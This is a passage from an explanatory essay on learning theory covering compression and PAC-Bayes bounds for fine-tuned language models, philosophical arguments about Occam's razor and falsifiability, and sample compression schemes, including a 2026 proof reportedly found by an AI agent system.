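In the two 2026 studies, the base model is part of the decoder, so its weights do not count towards the bound. The weights of Qwen3.5-4B would take 64 billion bits at 16 bits per parameter, while the mathematics adaptor takes 7,726 bits. The guarantee applies to the complete model's accuracy on new questions. But the bound is small because the base model needed little adjustment, and it does not explain how pretraining produced such a model.

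The theorem allows this as long as the base model is independent of the examples used in the bound. Lamb and colleagues say they know of no evidence that their benchmarks were in the base models' training data. Zhu and colleagues' general-knowledge questions include MMLU, a test published in 2021, and Qwen3.5 was released in February 2026. If the base model had been trained on some of these questions, the prior would depend on the sample and the guarantee would fail for that domain. A held-out test on the same questions would have the same problem.

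The model in the bound may also differ from the one people want to use. Dziugaite and Roy's guarantee applies to a network with random noise in its weights, and Zhou and colleagues' applies to a noisy MobileNet with two-thirds of its weights removed. Lamb and colleagues' adaptors are deterministic, so a company could deploy the exact classifier the guarantee covers, but they are less accurate than ordinary LoRA. On Aegis, the smaller Llama Guard model had a test error of 28.2% with the shared-scale adaptor and 11.8% with LoRA.

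A guarantee for a compressed model extends to the original only with a separate bound on how often the two disagree. Unlabelled examples are enough to estimate the disagreement rate, but they must be new, because the original may behave differently on its training data.

### Do the bounds explain generalisation?

Wilson, a co-author of the 2022 study of image classifiers, argues that bounds of this kind account for most of what seems puzzling about deep learning. On this view, a learner can use a very flexible class of hypotheses, instead of a small one, with a soft preference for simple solutions. It can still fit random labels, but the resulting hypothesis has a long description and so a large bound. On real data it finds a hypothesis with a short description, and the bound does not depend on the others in the class. Adding parameters does no harm if the trained network remains compressible.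 Wilson adds that none of this is special to neural networks, since a high-degree polynomial with stronger penalties on its higher-order coefficients behaves the same way.

Several experiments support this account. Lotfi and colleagues found that shuffling the pixels of CIFAR-10 images, which destroys their spatial structure, made the bound worse, while starting from a pretrained network improved it. Zhou and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different proportions of random labels. All of the networks fitted the training data, and removing half their weights did not reduce training accuracy. As more weights were removed, accuracy fell faster in the networks with more random labels. Zhou and colleagues also proved that a learner that overfits on average must produce outputs that are hard to compress, because the outputs must contain information about which examples were in the training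 set.

The bounds are much less successful at predicting which of two models will do better. In all 40 of Lamb and colleagues' cases, ordinary LoRA had a lower test error than the shared-scale adaptor, although LoRA's bound was vacuous. They report that shorter descriptions went with better bounds in 39 of the 40 cases, but description length is one of the inputs to the bound, so this is not independent evidence that shorter adaptors generalise better. A vacuous bound means only that this argument cannot rule out a high error, so something other than a short description must explain why ordinary LoRA does well.

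A more basic objection is that a good bound needs a suitable prior. Picard-Weibel and colleagues show in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* that the best guarantee any posterior can achieve depends only on how the prior distributes its weight over different levels of error. The 80-bit adaptor, for example, has a prior weight of about 2^(−93). If it classifies well, the bound establishes that good classifiers were at least that common under the prior, which is a substantive fact about the base model. The bound doesn't explain why they were that common, and if the prior was trained on part of the data, most of the explanation lies in that training.

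Wilson's account and this objection are compatible. The bounds explain how a model with far more parameters than examples can generalise, given that training finds a hypothesis with enough prior weight. They do not explain why real data sets have such hypotheses or why training finds them.

Dziugaite and Roy later addressed the part of this question that concerns the data. They proposed measuring a data set's complexity by the size of the smallest "teacher" network that achieves a given error on it. This teacher is a hypothetical small network, unlike the one in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. If a small teacher exists, a large network can compute the same function with many different settings of its weights, so the function has a large prior mass.

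For example, suppose a teacher network with ten hidden units classifies 60,000 MNIST images perfectly, and every weight can take 16 values, including zero. A network with 3,000 hidden units has about 2.36 million weights. It reproduces the teacher if ten of its units copy the teacher's and the other 2,990 have outgoing weights of zero. This fixes only about 10,850 weights, and the rest can take any value. Under a uniform prior, the networks that fit the data therefore have a total probability of at least 16^(−10,850), and choosing randomly among them gives a divergence of at most about 30,100. The Seeger–Langford form then bounds their average error at 39%, while counting all settings of the large network would give a vacuous bound.

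The result applies to networks drawn at random from those that fit the data. It would apply to networks trained by gradient descent only if training behaved much like random sampling, and experiments have given mixed results on whether it does.

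## Do these bounds justify preferring simpler hypotheses?

Occam's razor is the principle that we should prefer the simpler of two hypotheses that fit the data equally well. The bounds seem to support it, because each has a term that grows with the size of the class, its VC dimension, the length of a description or the distance from a prior, and a learner that keeps this term small gets a better guarantee. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether that is a reason to prefer simple hypotheses.

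### An argument from the fundamental theorem

In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg bases a defence of the razor on the fundamental theorem, which ties learnability to finite VC dimension. The argument has three premises:

1. Suppose a hypothesis class expresses what we already believe about a problem. A learning method is good, relative to those beliefs, if it is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best rule in the class.
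2. Such a guarantee exists only if the class has finite VC dimension, and a lower dimension makes it stronger.
3. VC dimension is a reasonable measure of how complex a class is.

Therefore, as far as our beliefs allow, we should express them as a simple class.

The argument does not depend on the premise that the truth is simple. Sterkenburg calls it a means-ends argument because it justifies choosing simple classes as a means of getting a guarantee.

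Without the qualification about our beliefs, the argument would always justify choosing a class with a single rule. Such a class has VC dimension 0, and a learner restricted to it always does exactly as well as the best rule in the class.

The guarantee also doesn't help if every rule in the class is poor, because it only bounds how much worse the chosen rule is than the best one. Suppose half the clinic's patients are ill, and the illness makes the blood reading either very low or very high, equally often, while healthy patients have readings in between. Every cut-off then misdiagnoses at least 25% of patients. Rules that classify up to two intervals of readings as ill have VC dimension 4 instead of 1, but one of them is perfect. With 1,000 patients and δ = 0.05, if such a rule fits all the records, the classical bound limits its error to 9.4%, so the richer class is the better choice here.

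Uniform convergence does offer some protection against a bad class. With enough records, a clinic using cut-offs would see a training error near 25% and could conclude that no cut-off works well.

Kevin Kelly, another philosopher, objects to the whole approach because he thinks the razor should help scientists find true theories, whereas learning theory deals with passive prediction from a fixed distribution. Acting on a belief can change the distribution that produced the data. Sterkenburg accepts these points as limits on where the argument applies.

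### Few hypotheses or short ones?

Occam's razor is usually about individual hypotheses, and so is the best-known argument for it from learning theory, which rests on a 1987 theorem by Blumer and colleagues about short descriptions. Daniel Herrmann criticised that argument in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020) by proving a very similar theorem about complex hypotheses. Herrmann argues that if the original theorem justifies Occam's razor, the new one justifies an "Anti-Occam's Razor" that favours complexity.

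The bound depends on how many rules the clinic considers, not on how long they are. If the clinic considers only the 760 conjunctions that mention exactly two of its 20 findings, it needs 225 patients in the realizable case with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. It needs the same number if, before seeing any records, it picks 760 of the 1,048,576 conjunctions that mention all 20 findings. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* makes the same point with computer programs whose serial numbers are prime. Most of these programs are very long, but there are few enough of them for the bound to work. Judea Pearl had already noted in 1978 that simplicity played only an incidental role in such results.

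Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that Herrmann omits key elements of what makes something an Occam algorithm, and that these elements rule out Anti-Occam algorithms. They regard Occam algorithms as a practical basis for designing learners rather than a failed attempt to justify Occam's razor.

Only finitely many descriptions are shorter than any given length, and there is no longest description, so a learner can go through them from the shortest up but not from the longest down. The weights in the union bound add up to at most 1, so only finitely many hypotheses can have a weight above any given positive level. In an infinite list, most long descriptions must therefore have small weights. But any particular long description can have a large weight, so the mathematics gives no reason to prefer a particular short hypothesis to a particular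 long one.

Sterkenburg sees a deeper problem in the arbitrary choice of language for describing hypotheses. VC dimension does not depend on that choice, which is why the argument from the fundamental theorem is about hypothesis classes.

### Does "simple" just mean "listed early"?

A learner that cannot commit to one small class can use structural risk minimisation (SRM), which takes a list of classes and penalises rules from the more complex ones. The learner has to choose the list, so the method is open to a charge of circularity. The philosopher John Norton argues that talk of simplicity stands in for specific background facts. On this view, a list used for curve fitting works well only if the early curves correspond to the stronger or more probable processes in the field. Preferring "simple" curves would then mean assuming that the truth is near the start of the list.

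Some mathematical results seem to support Norton. In *Simple Models in Complex Worlds*, Bargagli Stoffi, Cevolani and Gnecco (2022) compare SRM on a simple class and a complex one with plain empirical risk minimisation over both together. According to Sterkenburg's 2025 draft on regularisation, they found that SRM has the better bound on the sample size needed to choose from the correct class if the truth lies in the simple class, but the worse bound if it lies in the complex one.

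Sterkenburg replies with an idea that Peter Grünwald calls luckiness, which is that SRM can gain a lot if the truth is simple and loses little if it isn't. Suppose there are 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100, all with equal weight, and δ = 0.05. Leaving out a constant factor common to both, the error term is

√( (100 + ln 20) / m )

for empirical risk minimisation over the largest class, and

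√( (n + ln 20 + ln 100) / m )

for SRM if the nth class is the first to contain the best rule. For n = 25, SRM's term is 44% smaller. For n = 100, it is 2% larger. SRM has the smaller term for 95 of the 100 classes, so it is a sensible choice even for someone with no idea where the truth lies.

If the truth lies late in the list, the guarantee may be useless with either method. But Sterkenburg points out that the learner will probably notice, because the chosen rule will either have a high training error or come from a late class. The learner can then choose a better list, though the second attempt needs fresh data because the bound covers only classes fixed before the learner saw the sample.

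The reply answers the charge of circularity, because using a list can help even if we don't assume that its order is right. But it does not favour one list over another, since a list that began with a small class of convoluted rules would bring the same gain if one of those rules happened to be best. Sterkenburg also does not claim that the argument explains deep learning, where networks from extremely rich classes can do well without an explicit penalty for complexity.

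### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

For every learner there is some distribution on which it fails and another learner succeeds. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos concluded from such results that no general argument for simplicity can work, because for every field in which the simpler rule is more accurate, there is another in which it is less accurate.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald responded in 2021, as Sterkenburg explains, by distinguishing methods that take only data and return a rule from methods that also take a hypothesis class. Empirical risk minimisation is of the second kind. If we fix the class to be cut-offs, it becomes a method of the first kind, and it fails on patients whose illness can make the reading either very low or very high. But the general procedure is still guaranteed to find a nearly best rule in any class of finite VC dimension we give it.

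A justification of this kind is relative to the hypothesis class, so it cannot resolve David Hume's question of why we should trust any assumption about cases we have not seen. Sterkenburg sides with a long tradition in philosophy of science that sets this question aside, on the grounds that scientists always start with some beliefs and can ask how best to improve them without first proving them from nothing. A clinic with reason to think illness raises the reading has a reason to use cut-offs, and it can then use the theorem to choose a method and work out how many patients it needs.

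### Falsifiability

Karl Popper held that a good theory forbids a great deal and so runs a high risk of being refuted, and he identified simplicity with falsifiability. VC dimension looks like a version of this idea. If a class has VC dimension d, then for any d + 1 points there is some labelling that would refute the claim that the class contains a perfect rule. If the dimension is infinite, then for every m there are m points on which no labelling could refute that claim.

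Popper's own measure was the largest number d such that no set of d observations can refute the theory, whereas VC dimension requires only one set of d points that cannot refute it. For half-planes, Popper's number is 2, because three points on a line can refute the class, but the VC dimension is 3. For the one-parameter sine rules, Popper's number is at most 3, because four equally spaced points can refute them, but the VC dimension is infinite.

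David Corfield, Bernhard Schölkopf and Vladimir Vapnik argued in 2009 that VC dimension is a better measure of falsifiability than Popper's, and the philosopher Gilbert Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni agree. They are right about prediction, since no algorithm can PAC learn the sine rules, even though these rules score low on Popper's measure.

Harman and Kulkarni (2011), in *Statistical learning theory as a framework for the philosophy of induction*, present statistical learning theory as an alternative to Bayesian accounts of induction. In this theory, the probability distribution is objective but unknown, and the question is which methods are reliable under it. But they are reluctant to call VC dimension a measure of simplicity. In their book *Reliable Reasoning*, they describe structural risk minimization as trading fit against "something else", because a sine curve seems simple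 but the class of sine curves has infinite VC dimension. Vapnik went further and suggested that statistical learning theory should perhaps discard Occam's razor, since the number of parameters is not what matters.

Sterkenburg answers that a class able to fit almost any data is complex in an ordinary sense, even if its formula is short. People can reasonably use "simple" in either sense, but only the one that VC dimension captures has a theorem connecting it to prediction.

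### PAC guarantees and Bayesian confidence

A Bayesian starts with a prior distribution over possible truths and updates it when data arrive. Suppose the highest healthy reading in the blood test records is 5.0, the lowest sick reading is 5.1, and a perfect cut-off lies between them. With a uniform prior, a Bayesian concludes that the true cut-off has a 50% chance of being below 5.05. A different prior could give a different figure.

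PAC theory gives no such figure. Its 95% guarantee for 60 patients holds for every distribution of readings and needs no prior, but it describes the method before the data arrive. We need a further principle, such as Bayes' theorem with a prior, to say how confident we should be in the rule we got.

Aaronson sums up the PAC attitude as "take Murphy's Law as your epistemic axiom". Within the chosen class, the learner assumes that the truth is as unhelpful as possible and tries to do reasonably well anyway. In the comments on the lecture, Aaronson considers whether this could be a form of Bayesian reasoning. A uniform prior with an infinite penalty for bad guesses would imitate the worst case over truths. But PAC learning only has to succeed on most samples, and Aaronson could not see how to express this mixture of worst case and average case as a Bayesian decision rule.

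Both approaches still need assumptions. A commenter, Wei Dai, asked whether PAC learning solves the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle. Something is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the puzzle is why we should expect emeralds first examined after that date to be green rather than blue. Dai suspected that PAC theory assumes the problem away by drawing all examples independently from one distribution. Aaronson replied that the learner also has to restrict the class, for instance to concepts of limited complexity, which excludes sufficiently complicated grue-like concepts. He conceded that some would call this assuming the problem away, while others would call it an important insight about learning.

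VC dimension alone doesn't favour "all emeralds are green" over "all emeralds are grue", because it is a property of a class of rules, and the class containing only these two has dimension 1. If all the training examples come from before the date in the definition of grue and all the new cases come from after it, the two sets have different distributions, so the guarantee no longer applies.

### Keeping four points

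We can summarise labelled data with a short hypothesis, or by keeping a few of the examples and reconstructing a rule from them. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, treat these as the two classical links between learning and compression. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced the second, called sample compression, in 1986.

*Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates sample compression with upright rectangles in the plane. Suppose each example is a person's height and weight, and some rectangle contains exactly the people of medium build. Now draw the smallest rectangle around all the medium-build examples. At most four of them determine it, the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest, so anyone who receives these four can redraw it. The redrawn rectangle contains all the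 medium-build examples and nobody else in the sample, because it lies inside the true rectangle. Four examples are therefore enough to recover the labels of the whole sample, whatever its size.

In general, a compressor sends at most k of the m examples, plus at most b extra bits, and a reconstructor must return a rule that fits all m examples. The limits k and b must not depend on m.

The union bound also shows that compression implies generalisation. If the positions the compressor keeps and the extra bits are fixed before the sample is drawn, the reconstructed rule depends only on the examples at those positions, so the remaining examples, at least m − k of them, are an independent test set. The rest of the proof is the same as for a finite class, with the number of possible choices of positions and bits replacing the number of hypotheses, and m − k replacing m.

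Rectangles need no extra bits, and the number of ways to keep up to four of the m examples grows only like m⁴/24. With ε and δ both at 0.05, 497 examples are enough, compared with 351 for the direct geometric proof and 5,135 for the general VC formula.

A fixed number of bits can name only finitely many rules, but a single kept example, such as one patient's reading, can specify any cut-off on the real line.

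### Can every learnable class be compressed?

Littlestone and Warmuth also asked whether the converse holds, that is, whether a compressor for a class of finite VC dimension d can always summarise a realizable sample by a number of examples that depends only on d. Sally Floyd and Warmuth conjectured in 1995 that a number proportional to d is enough. Early methods kept on the order of d log m examples, which still grows with the sample size m.

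In 2016, Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff removed the dependence on m with a scheme of size 2^O(d), which is at most exponential in d. Their reconstructor takes a majority vote over a short list of hypotheses. The list's length depends on the VC dimension of the dual class, in which points and hypotheses swap roles, and that dimension can be exponential in d.

In November 2026, Cai and colleagues published a proof that O(d² log² d) examples suffice, together with O(d log² d) extra bits. Cogentic, a Google system that coordinates several AI agents, found the proof autonomously using the model Gemini 4 Carbon. The researchers asked it to resolve the conjecture and gave it no hints. Its first scheme had a size of roughly d¹⁶, which it reduced to about d⁶, then d³ and finally d², at a total cost of about $344. The researchers later simplified the proof.

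In the new scheme, the compressor and the reconstructor agree beforehand on an order for the hypotheses in the class. For any set W of points, two hypotheses belong to the same group if they label every point in W the same way. The reconstructor takes the first hypothesis in each group as its representative, without needing to know the labels of W. By the Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma, there are at most (|W| + 1)^d groups.

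Suppose some weighted mixture of representatives puts at most a quarter of its weight on the wrong answer for every example in the sample. The compressor can then find weights for a correct vote step by step. It starts with equal weights, finds the example on which the weighted representatives do worst, lowers the weight of those that got it wrong, and repeats. After on the order of d log d rounds, a vote using the weights averaged over the rounds gets every example right. The reconstructor can repeat this calculation from the labelled examples selected in these rounds, so the compressor sends only those examples, not the weights.

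The hard part is choosing W. The proof starts with one group and puts all the weight on a hypothesis that fits the sample. Each round moves weight within the groups towards earlier hypotheses, accepting slightly more error, and then adds points to W that split the groups. If the representatives now carry at least a quarter of the weight, the process stops. Otherwise, the entropy of the groups' weights, which measures how evenly the weight is spread, has risen by at least a fixed amount. The entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of groups, and that logarithm is at most d log(|W| + 1), so the process must stop within O(d log d) rounds.

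The constants are enormous. For d = 4, the VC dimension of the rectangles, the proof allows the compressor to keep more than 77 billion examples. The theorem doesn't improve the guarantees for learning either, because it gives a sample size that grows roughly as d²/ε, while the optimal size for a fixed δ is of order d/ε. It matters because it links learning closely to summarising, by showing that every learnable yes/no class has summaries whose size is at most polynomial in d. This link fails with infinitely many labels, where Pabbaraju showed in 2024 that some learnable classes have no compression scheme of bounded size.

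A short summary can still produce a complex hypothesis. The reconstructor also needs to know the class and the agreed order, which the summary's size does not include. The rule it returns is a weighted vote over as many as (k + 1)^d hypotheses, and this rule need not belong to the class. Chernikov (2026) proves in *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes* that the reconstructor can always return a member of the class, but with a summary of size up to 2^O(d).

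Floyd and Warmuth's conjecture that O(d) examples suffice remains open. Some classes need at least d examples, but nobody has found a class of binary classifiers that needs more than d labelled examples.
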